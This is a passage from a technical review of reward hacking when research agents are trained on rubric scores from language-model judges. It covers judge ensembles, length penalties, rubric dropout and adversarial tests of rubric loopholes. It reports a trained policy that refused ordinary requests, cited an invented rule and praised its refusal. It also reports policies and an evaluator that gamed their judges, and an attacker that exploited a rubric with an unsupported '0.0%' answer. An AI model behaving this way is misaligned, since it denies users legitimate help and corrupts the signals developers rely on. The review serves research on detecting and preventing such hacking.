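The rate was better in *YouRA* (2026), where AI systems wrote scientific papers and four language models looked for invented methods, results and citations. Three human annotators and a separate auditor confirmed 75.2% of the flags. A raw count of flagged claims can therefore overstate the error rate considerably. If a checker flags a share $f$ of all claims, a share $p$ of the flags is right and a share $m$ of the unflagged claims is wrong, the true error rate is

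$$e = f\,p + (1-f)\,m$$

If 20% of claims are flagged and 75.2% of the flags are correct, the flagged claims add 15 percentage points to the error rate. At the cardiology checker's 47%, they add 9. If 5% of the unflagged claims are also wrong, those add another 4 points. Audits often validate only the flags, but estimating $m$, the share of unflagged claims that are wrong, requires checking some unflagged claims too.

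Most human audits cover a small sample because checking reports is expensive and slow. *LiveResearchBench* (2025) calls human evaluation of reports "costly and hard to scale", and according to *DeepFact*, a report may contain hundreds of claims, each of which can take hours to check.

People may also be drawn to long, polished reports. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour length, and some of that preference may come from the people who supplied the training data. An auditor who compares one claim with one source is less likely to be swayed by length and polish than one who rates the whole report. StepFun's evaluators compared complete reports, so they were probably more susceptible. A fluent error about defrost cycles may also fool anyone who doesn't know the subject, and Han and colleagues raise the same concern about model judges.

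### From a fault to its cause

An audit of a finished agent can show that a fault exists, but not that training on a judge's score caused it. The agent may have invented figures before reinforcement learning, or it may invent them when a search returns nothing useful. OPPO's audit covers commercial agents, open models and frameworks that coordinate existing models. These systems have different training histories, but the audit reports shares of errors for all of them together.

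Tracing an error through a research agent helps show which step introduced it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this for three open-source systems in which several language-model agents divide the work of searching, summarising and writing. Each agent passes information to the next, and any of them may distort it or lose its citation. The researchers therefore check what an agent produces in each call against the input it received. If the summariser adds a saving of €300 that its source page doesn't contain, they attribute the error to the summariser, even if the writer repeats the figure in the report.

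In AI-Q, one of the systems, the orchestrator (the agent that coordinates the others) introduced 84.7% of the errors in final reports. About 31% of those were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes, so the orchestrator's citation mistakes made up nearly 60% of all errors. Hirsch and colleagues identify a component for developers to repair but don't show why it fails. An orchestrator that has never trained on a rubric could mishandle citations just as badly.

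To link the fault to the reward, auditors would have to check the same agent at several points in training, using the same questions and, where possible, the same search results. Even with perfectly accurate labels, they would need about 900 claims from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of faulty claims from 15% to 20%. They would need more than that in practice, because claims within a report tend to fail together. At an hour per claim, checking 900 claims from each of two versions would take 1,800 hours, nearly two thirds of the labour that went into ResearchRubrics.

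### Audits that changed the training

Much smaller checks have already changed how developers train. StepFun compared model judges with human experts and dropped partial credit as a result. In *Thomson*, the developers similarly calibrated their report scores against experts and revised how they verify claims after testing the method. They also wanted rubrics that a professional in the same field could apply correctly without experience of the particular niche. In both cases, people checked the scoring, not the trained agent's claims.

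Developers can also act on an audit without retraining any model. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) looks for claims that go further than their evidence. The auditing model states how broad and how certain a claim is, sets out what the evidence establishes and what counts against it, and rates the repair needed from 1 (none) to 5 (replace the claim). For example, "Heat pumps are cheaper to run in cold climates", based on one field trial, might be rated 2 because it needs an added limitation. When the agents revised their reports using the evidence from the audit, their scores on expert rubrics rose by 4.4 points for the model Luna and 12.0 points for Sonnet 5. Evidently, a report's claims can become more accurate while its rubric score rises, at least when the agent receives the missing evidence.

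Some developers use prompts to forbid bad habits in advance. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where models write research plans rather than cited reports, the prompt tells the model to avoid verbosity, not to claim results it doesn't have and not to praise its own plan. If the prompt includes the rubric, the model must address the criteria without mentioning them directly. The developers evidently expected that the model might otherwise praise itself and repeat rubric keywords. But a prompt doesn't change the reward, so a judge that scores self-praise highly would still reinforce any that the model wrote.

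The clearest case of an audit changing a training run was also one of the easiest. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues designed their filter against flattery and self-praise just by reading the answers with unusually high rewards. A habit that the judge overrates will be most common among these answers, so a person may need to read only a few dozen to see it. Top-scoring answers aren't a representative sample, though, so reading them can't show how common the habit is overall. Invented figures are harder to find this way, because they look like real ones until someone checks the source.

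## Trials of stronger judges and judge ensembles

Developers can also improve the grading by training agents with a stronger judge or a judge ensemble, which combines several judges' scores into one reward. An ensemble should help if its judges have different weaknesses, because a passage that gets an inflated score from one judge may not get one from the others.

Suppose three judges each wrongly credit the empty sentence about defrost cycles 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three credit it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If their errors coincide, all three credit it in 20% of cases, and the two extra judges only add cost. The benefit of independence also depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. The table shows the average share of full credit the sentence earns.

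| Rule | Independent errors | Coinciding errors |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% |
| Average of three judges | 20% | 20% |
| Credit if at least two agree | 10.4% | 20% |
| Credit only if all three agree | 0.8% | 20% |

Averaging the judges' scores, the simplest rule, doesn't lower the expected credit, but it makes the credit less erratic and dilutes a bias that only one judge has. If one judge always credits self-praise and the other two never do, self-praise earns a third of what it would earn under the first judge alone. Even that reduction may not help under GRPO, which can turn a small bonus into a large advantage. Requiring unanimity removes far more undeserved credit, but it also withholds some deserved credit. If each judge independently credits a proper section on defrost cycles 90% of the time, all three credit it only 73% of the time.

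These error rates also apply only to what the policy writes before training. If all three judges credit the 0.8% because of something in its wording, training will make that wording more common.

### How independent judges are

The earlier finding that nine judges are worth about two independent ones comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They answered 1,000 such questions, each of which 100 people had also answered. The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that $k$ correlated ones are worth:

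$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

By this measure, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and three judges to about 1.7. At this correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. In the heat-pump example, two judges would both credit the empty sentence about 10% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Under a standard model of correlated errors (the beta-binomial), all three would do so about 7% of the time, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent.

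Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. On three of the four datasets Kohli tested, the best single judge was 2.5 to 6.5 points more accurate than the panel's majority vote, though a developer would need labelled examples to identify that judge.

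Some of the shared errors may be defensible answers, since people often disagreed about these questions. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a preference test with fixed answers. None of the tasks involved a rubric or a long report, so the judges' errors could be more or less correlated in those settings.

### From reward models to language-model judges

Researchers tried ensembles before rubric training existed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined five reward models and found that the ensemble usually gave better results than a single model, especially if its members differed in their initial training on general text and not only in fine-tuning. But summaries of online posts still doubled in length, as did a measure of how much they copied from the source, because all five models favoured length and copying. When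 the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, much like the answers in Pham's later experiments. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later ensembles that need less computation, such as those whose members share most of a network.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble of four language models as judges of solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability that the models gave to "Yes" when they evaluated a solution. It was smoother than a single model's reward, and accuracy improved at first. With further training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the policy itself, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit.

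### Using disagreement between two judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested judge ensembles with rubric rewards. They used rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions without searching. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating instead of judging each criterion separately.

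They first kept the rubrics fixed and trained the model separately with each of five judges. The untrained model scored 25.7 out of 100 on the English questions in HealthBench. After training, the score ranged from 29.6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 33.9 with GPT-4o-mini. Training with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud's experiments, gave a score of 32.2, lower than training with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in those experiments. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which may have favoured the policy trained with it.

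Liu and colleagues then combined pairs of judges. Training on a plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings gave a score of 30.7, between the scores from training with each judge alone. They therefore added confidence weighting and a disagreement mask.

Confidence weighting uses the probabilities that a judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. From these the software calculates the judge's expected rating $E$ and the variance $V$, which is high when the judge is unsure. The judge's weight is $c = 1/(1+V)$, and the reward is

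$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{c_1E_1 + c_2E_2}{c_1 + c_2}$$

If one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, their expected ratings are 4 and 3, and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The weighted average is 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

The disagreement mask applies when the two ratings differ by more than a set limit, which in the medical runs was 30% of the scale's range, or 1.2 points. The software replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so its advantage is zero and training neither reinforces nor discourages it. The answer in the example stays in because its ratings are one point apart. If the second judge had been certain of a 2, the mask would have dropped it.

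One answer from additional runs shows why confidence weighting alone isn't enough. The rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, but the answer said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 and a newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. Because 4.99 means that GPT-4o-mini was almost certain, confidence weighting would have left its rating with nearly full weight, whereas the mask dropped the answer.

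In four runs with this pair, the mask dropped about a quarter of all answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the dropped answers higher than the other judge had. The judges therefore disagreed mostly because GPT-4o-mini was more lenient. The mask can't detect a habit that both judges overrate. Training with either DeepSeek or GPT-4o-mini as the only judge produced answers more than twice as long as the original model's, so the mask could easily have missed a shared preference for length.

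### How solid the gains are

Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained models' answers, but they did have GLM-5.3-Flash regrade the same HealthBench answers. This judge is from another model family and had not supplied any reward.

| Training judge or judges | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighting and mask | 36.4 | 35.5 |
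| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average and mask | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Gemini | 29.6 | 28.5 |

The best ensemble beat the best single judge by 2.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded and by 2.3 when GLM did. The other ensemble also beat every single judge under GPT-4o-mini, but it scored below DeepSeek alone under GLM. The two policies trained only on GPT judges lost the most when GLM regraded them, so part of their original scores probably came from features that GPT-4o-mini overrates.

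The gain also depended on using both mechanisms. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting without the mask gave 33.0, and the mask with ordinary ratings gave 29.5. Both results are lower than either judge achieved alone.

Chance may explain some of these differences. Liu and colleagues tested several limits for the mask on 1,000 questions, using the Gemini and DeepSeek pair. The score was 31.4 without a mask and 33.0 at the chosen limit of 30%, but only 27.3 at 35%, where the mask dropped just 2% of answers. Dropping so few answers is unlikely to lower the score by four points, so scores probably vary by several points from one training run to another. The reported confidence intervals for HealthBench cover variation between test questions, not between training runs.

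The limit for the best ensemble was chosen on half of the questions, and the result was confirmed on the other half. This rules out a limit that suits only particular questions, but it doesn't rule out a lucky training run, because a model from such a run would do well on both halves.

The science results are more reliable because they average five training runs and come from a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Training with the best ensemble produced a score of 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge, a difference that isn't statistically significant. A pair of judges may improve medical answers, but it has not been shown to improve scientific accuracy.

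### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score might detect that a passage is empty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this on general instructions, not research reports. The researchers trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to match the scores of a gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then used the smaller judges' scores as rewards to train policies.

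Every policy trained on a judge that scored without reasoning ended up hacking it. The training judge gave nearly perfect scores while the gold-standard judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, and giving the largest one a rubric for each instruction didn't prevent it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept gaining on the gold-standard score, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. One of these policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. All of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected followed this strategy. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target the strategy, but the judge still didn't detect it.

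This policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, also had a win rate of 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Its win rate was only 39.1% on the harder general prompts, and policies based on two Qwen models didn't do as well, so we can't infer from the 89.6% how often an unrelated judge will fail this badly.

With reasoning judges, the hacking spread to the gold-standard judge, while the training judges also gave these policies nearly full marks. Gupta and Joshi put this less exactly, saying that reasoning judges moved the hacking to the gold-standard judge. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the high gold-standard scores, because policies hacked only the training judges when those judges hadn't first learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning.

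Agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set did not predict these results. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had slightly higher agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (0.86).

These results also cast some doubt on the strong judge in Mahmoud's experiments, which was the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Those runs ended well before 700 steps, and the steep rise here began only after that point. But refusing would be unlikely to work there, because a refusal would fail almost every criterion in a typical rubric.

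Developers can also train a judge against known tricks. In one trial that Gupta and Joshi review, fine-tuning a judge on short texts that had fooled it reduced the average number of wrongly accepted answers during training from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found texts that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The tricks were meaningless snippets and the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the method may work less well against a plausible paragraph of padding.

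### The cost of better judging for long reports

Liu and colleagues' best pair of judges, both cheap models, cost $4.46 for one run of 6,400 medical answers. Using GPT-4o alone cost $18.42 and produced a worse policy.

Judging reports costs much more. DR Tulu's full run produced about a million reports, and the rubrics in ResearchRubrics average 26 criteria. Checking each criterion separately would take about 27 million verdicts per judge. At Liu's price per answer, a pair of judges would cost about $19,000 and GPT-4o about $77,000. The actual costs would probably be higher, because the medical answers had at most 1,024 tokens and reports are much longer.

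Reasoning makes judges more expensive to run. The most thorough judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, which would come to 26 billion tokens over 27 million verdicts. The judges in that study already used as many processors as policy training did. StepFun trained its own smaller judge to avoid this kind of expense.

None of these trials used an ensemble to reward a full deep-research agent, and the disagreement mask would need changes before it suited one. Suppose one judge gives the empty sentence on defrost cycles full credit and the other gives it none. Their scores for the whole heat-pump report would differ by only 0.20, below the 30% limit, so the mask would leave the undeserved credit in place. Comparing the judges' scores on each criterion would reveal the disagreement and let the software ignore only the disputed criterion, instead of discarding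 a report that took up to ten tool calls to produce.

Extra judges are least useful against unsupported claims, because judges that don't receive the retrieved pages are likely to accept the same invented figures. Giving one judge those pages would probably catch more of these claims than adding two judges without them.

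## Trials of penalties and better rubrics

A stronger judge applies a rubric more accurately, but it can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Developers can also change the reward itself by penalizing the policy for extra words or known faults, and they can look for loopholes in a rubric before training on it.

### What a limit on length changes

The simplest measure is a cap, which cuts off every answer at a fixed length. It doesn't penalize words below that length, so the policy can still pad its answers up to the cap. In science runs in *Rubric Dropout*, a model trained on ordinary rubric rewards eventually reached the limit with every answer, and late in training its answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists. A lower cap doesn't necessarily lead to better content either, and halving the limit in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* hardly improved the content.

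A length penalty subtracts a small amount for every word. The table shows three passages the policy could add to the heat-pump report, how much each would raise the rubric score, and the net change after a penalty of 0.0005 or 0.001 per word.

| Added passage | Words | Rubric score | After 0.0005 per word | After 0.001 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sentence on defrost cycles | 6 | +0.10 | +0.097 | +0.094 |
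| Proper section on defrost cycles | 150 | +0.20 | +0.125 | +0.050 |
| Page on how refrigerants work | 300 | 0 | −0.150 | −0.300 |

With the lower penalty, the policy loses points for the page on refrigerants, as intended, and the proper section still scores higher than the empty sentence. With the higher penalty, the empty sentence scores higher because it gets its points in far fewer words. The order changes at about 0.0007 per word, so a penalty that is slightly too strong leads the policy to replace padding with keyword matching. StepFun's rule of giving no credit for half-met criteria would prevent this, provided the judge marks the sentence as only a partial match.

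A length-normalised score divides the points by the number of words, which favours brevity even more. A 1,000-word report that scores 0.65 gets 0.65 points per thousand words, while a 100-word summary that half explains the loss of efficiency scores only 0.25 but gets 2.5 points per thousand. Developers would need to set a minimum length in the denominator, like the minimum number of bullet points in *GLoC-EHR*.

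Penalising one habit also doesn't stop the policy from developing others. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues penalised long answers, but their model still began to use "must" and "should" more often. In Pham's experiments, penalties on copying or on drift from the original model mostly moved the problem to refusals and empty sentences. But leaving length out of the reward altogether is risky too, since answers in the audio-reasoning experiments then grew without limit.

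Developers can instead ask for brevity in the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces a generated rubric for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Two of its 16 criteria call for a brief answer that stays on the subject. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a separate section on the upper age limit, and two synonymous terms used twice each. A policy trained on this rubric would score lower if it wrote briefly than if it ignored the criteria on brevity.

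### Negative criteria and unforeseen faults

A negative criterion can penalise a fault that a length limit would not affect, but only if its author foresaw the fault. The heat-pump rubric has a negative criterion for the claim that heat pumps cannot heat a house in below-freezing weather, but none for the claim that they use no electricity. Some developers add a standard set of negative criteria to every rubric. *Rubric Dropout* cites RIFL, which uses such a set to penalise known failure modes, and points out that somebody has to write the criteria.

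A rubric writer who has the right fault in mind may still describe only half of it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer, each with a list of claims that an honest answer must not make. For a question about vitamin D and mortality, the first version of the list guarded against overclaiming in only one direction, so an answer that vitamin D definitely does not reduce mortality passed, even though the evidence was too weak to settle the question. Qin and colleagues then rewrote the list to prohibit a definite answer in either direction.

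The wording of a penalty can also leave a way around it. Huang's filter gave no reward to answers whose opening sentence praised the user's question, so a policy could in principle move the praise to the second sentence. A broader criterion, such as "makes a claim that its sources do not support", would cover many mistakes that nobody foresaw, but the judge can apply it only if it has the sources. DR Tulu's evolving rubrics reduce the need to predict faults, though a model still has to notice each one.

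### Changing which criteria count

With a fixed rubric, a shortcut that satisfies a criterion earns points at every step. *Rubric Dropout* makes that reward unreliable by randomly removing some of the criteria, typically 30% or 50%, each time the software calculates a reward. The policy doesn't see the rubric in either case. At least three criteria always remain, and all answers to the same question face the same ones, because otherwise their scores would not be comparable. The reward is

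$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't.

Of the eight heat-pump reports, seven scored 0.65 and one gained an extra 0.10 from its empty sentence on defrost cycles. If the software drops the criterion on defrost cycles, all eight reports score 6.5 out of 8, or 0.81, and the sentence's advantage falls from +2.6 to zero. The criterion may count again at the next step, so the sentence still raises the score, but less often.

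One might expect the same to happen to real improvements, since dropout can't distinguish a deserved point from an undeserved one. The difference lies in how many criteria an improvement affects. Let $u$ be a report's lead over the group's average in weighted points, and $\delta_k$ its lead on criterion $k$ alone. If the software drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u(m)] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u(m)] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

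Suppose two reports each lead by 2 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth half a point each. If $f$ is 0.5, both leads shrink to 1 point on average, but the standard deviation across steps is 1 point for the first report and 0.5 for the second. The training signal in favour of the report that is better in several respects is therefore steadier.

These formulas describe the lead before GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation. That division may strengthen the effect. If the other seven reports have equal scores, any lead, however small, gives the eighth an advantage of +2.6. A lead on one criterion disappears in half of the steps, while a lead on four disappears only when the software drops all four, in about 6% of steps. The paper presents this kind of explanation as an intuition, not as something its experiments establish. A report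 that improves on a single difficult criterion would also lose half of its reinforcement.

### How well dropout worked

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on generated medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The models answered questions and were not research agents. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to questions from outside the training data. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, and its grades were not used as rewards. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, and the science test was 368 questions from ResearchQA. The table shows average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

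| Model size | Test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Eleven of the twelve dropout results are higher than the result without dropout, and the twelfth is the same. In the largest model's science runs, dropout also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge credited and Claude rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5%. The gains were largest on criteria that require analysis. After 600 steps with 50% dropout, the largest model met 55.9% of the criteria that require a comparison, up from 41.9% without dropout.

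Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Without dropout, the largest model's science score peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points. With 50% dropout, it peaked at 69.8 and fell by 16.4 points. Stopping near the peak would have gained more than dropout did, but a developer would need a held-out judge to know when to stop. The training reward would not have revealed the decline, because it averaged above 92% between steps 400 and 600 in all of these runs.

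The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single run. The largest gain, 3.0 points, was for the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, slightly below the score without dropout. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are harder to attribute to chance.

Removing one criterion does little if another rewards almost the same thing. The rubric for nursemaid's elbow has three criteria on how rare the injury becomes after a certain age. With 50% dropout, all three disappear only about one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so all three would disappear half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. However, the 2.8 comes from the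 later of two runs of each method, and in the earlier runs Block Dropout was 1.1 points behind.

The researchers also tried the opposite, giving more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. That method, POW3R, scored 27.0 on the medical test, 1.2 points below ordinary training. DR Tulu similarly keeps the criteria with the widest spread, so it might also favour criteria that the policy is learning to exploit, but a 1.2-point difference between single runs is weak evidence for that.

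Claude was not used in training, but like the training judge, it graded answers against rubrics. Its grades could reveal credit that the training judge gave by mistake, but not the kind of damage that Mahmoud and colleagues found when judges compared answers without a rubric. The test also can't show whether dropout improves citations, because the largest model met at most 0.5% of the citation criteria with or without dropout.

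### Attacking a rubric before training

If a rubric has a loophole, someone can look for it before the policy does. *ImpossibleRubrics* measures how often this succeeds. Each of its 169 tasks consists of a question, a small set of documents and a certificate that lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. The question presses for a conclusion that the documents don't support. The test has four steps:

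1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. An attacker, usually Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score that answer and an honest one.
4. A checking model, normally also Claude Opus 5, compares the attacker's answer with the certificate.

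The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One task asks for the probability, to one decimal place and without hedging, that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. According to the documents, no trials have tested whether it prevents infection, and the evidence on hospital patients has very low certainty. They give no probability, so an honest answer has to explain why none can be calculated. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave 20 of 100 points for stating that the preventive probability is 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials exist, and 15 points for avoiding all uncertain language. The attacker answered "0.0%" and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

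Under the rubric, missing evidence counts as evidence of no effect, and a policy trained on it would learn to make the same mistake in a confident tone. The agent writing the heat-pump report has a similar incentive to make an unsupported claim if the user asks for an exact saving and no field trial has measured one.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics written by eleven models on 150 tasks. The attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with the other models in between. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. On those same tasks, the attacker never exploited rubrics that followed the certificates, so a safe rubric was possible, at least for someone who already knew what an honest answer looked like.

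Asking for a better rubric helped only partly. Qin and colleagues added an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming. On the 45 difficult tasks, the exploitation rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons. Qin and colleagues didn't check whether the new rubrics also rewarded needless refusals.

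The measured rate of exploitation depends heavily on which model checks the certificates. Given the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, three checking models found exploitation in 33%, 76% and 67% of cases. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing rubric writers under one checker than for estimating how many rubrics are unsafe.

*ImpossibleRubrics* also doesn't measure how a policy would exploit these loopholes during training. The attacker reads the rubric, whereas a policy has to discover by trial and error what the rubric rewards. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, the danger depends partly on how often the policy already produces the exploiting answer. A confident "0.0%" is probably not rare when a question demands a single number.

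### Repairing the loopholes

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar attacks to repair rubrics. In one example, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor method has an attacker write such an answer and name its defect. The attack succeeds if the answer earns full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect seriously lowers its quality. A repair model then revises the rubric, in this case by adding a check on the location. The software accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds but stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

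The repairs still depend on which defects the attacker produces. To test whether writing complete bad answers helps, Yang and colleagues used rubrics to choose between two answers whose relative quality was known. Across nine test sets, accuracy was 70.1% with the original rubrics, 77.1% with the repaired ones, and 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects. On one group of tests, the repaired rubrics averaged only 4.66 criteria, up from 4.36, so most of the benefit came from better criteria rather than more of them. This matters because longer rubrics might simply reward longer answers.

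Yang and colleagues also measured the effect on training, which Qin and colleagues did not. They wrote rubrics for 2,000 real chat queries and used the rubrics to train three small models with GRPO. GPT-4.1 then compared the models' answers with a standard set of answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. Because model judges tend to rate long answers higher, AlpacaEval also gives a win rate that corrects for length.

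| Model | Win rate | Original model | Original rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Uncorrected | 16.5 | 19.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Corrected for length | 15.6 | 18.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Uncorrected | 27.7 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Corrected for length | 28.9 | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Uncorrected | 48.8 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected for length | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.4 |

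Repaired rubrics gave better results in every row, but about 60% of the apparent gain for Qwen2.5-7B was associated with length. Training with repaired rubrics raised that model's win rate by 11.9 points before correcting for length and by 4.7 points after. For Qwen2.5-3B, the correction made almost no difference. ChasingTail, another method of refining rubrics, narrowly beat RubricArmor on the uncorrected win rate for Qwen2.5-7B but lost on the corrected one.

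Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the repairs reduce reward hacking. The training judge could still have credited text that it shouldn't have, and the win rates wouldn't distinguish such errors from real gains. The queries were also ordinary chat requests, where an attacker can find a defect without checking dozens of sources. A research report might contain a hundred facts, and it would be impractical to add a criterion for each one that an attacker falsified.

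### Rubrics that learn from readers or from the writer

Two groups working on research reports trained the model that writes the rubric, so that the reward would keep separating good reports from bad ones. A reward is saturated when nearly every report gets full marks, and its scores then give little guidance.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write rubrics for individual questions that fit people's choices between pairs of reports. The reward also includes format requirements and a language model's evaluation of the rubrics. The human choices limit drift, since the policy can't change them during training. They may also limit what can be learned from the rubric, because a choice between two reports doesn't show which facts or qualities decided it. If readers chose the longer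 or more confident report, the model could learn to write rubrics that reward length or confidence.

According to the paper, the learned rubrics gave stronger training and evaluation signals. But it calls its evaluation partly subjective and says that factuality and depth of reasoning remain hard to assess. It suggests adding targeted human feedback to the language models' assessments, which would better test whether training had helped readers.

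Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, have one model learn to write reports and evaluate them. Their method, SCORE, is a different project from the rubric trees of Zhu, Wei and colleagues. In its evaluator role, the model chooses several qualities to grade, such as citation or diversity of views, and gives them weights. In its writer role, it searches and writes eight reports per question. The evaluator then runs its own searches to check them. Each report's reward is

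$$R = a\left(1 + \sum_j w_j\, s_j\right)$$

where $a$ is a score for the report's overall validity or accuracy, $s_j$ its score on quality $j$ and $w_j$ the weight of that quality. Since $a$ multiplies everything else, a report judged entirely invalid earns nothing, however well written it is. An ordinary weighted rubric would let the other qualities make up for it.

The evaluator's reward is the weakest part of the design. It is higher when the conclusions of the eight reports share more distinctive words, because a good rubric is supposed to lead to reproducible results. But eight reports that all conclude "further research is needed" would also be consistent. When Zhu, Cai and colleagues stopped updating the writer, the evaluator hacked its reward by learning to choose superficial rubrics that produced similar text, and valid citations fell sharply.

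SCORE has several safeguards against such drift. GPT-5.2 reviews the training statistics every five steps and can change which qualities the evaluator may or must choose and how much checking it must do. A report gets no reward if the evaluator has searched too little, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its original version. These safeguards were not enough for longer training. With more data, the reward rose and then fell as the writer found the evaluator's blind spots. Training also collapsed when the writer produced ten reports per question instead of eight. Zhu, Cai and colleagues recommend strict early stopping, and their own runs lasted only 50 to 120 steps.

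The SCORE experiments used two small models and two kinds of research software, one that decides each step as it goes and one that plans first. The table shows results on DeepResearch Bench, including a comparison with DPO.

| Software and model | Overall score: before / DPO / SCORE | Valid citations (%): before / DPO / SCORE | Readability: before / SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 / 26.1 / 30.1 | 22.6 / 28.0 / 30.6 | 36.3 / 33.7 |
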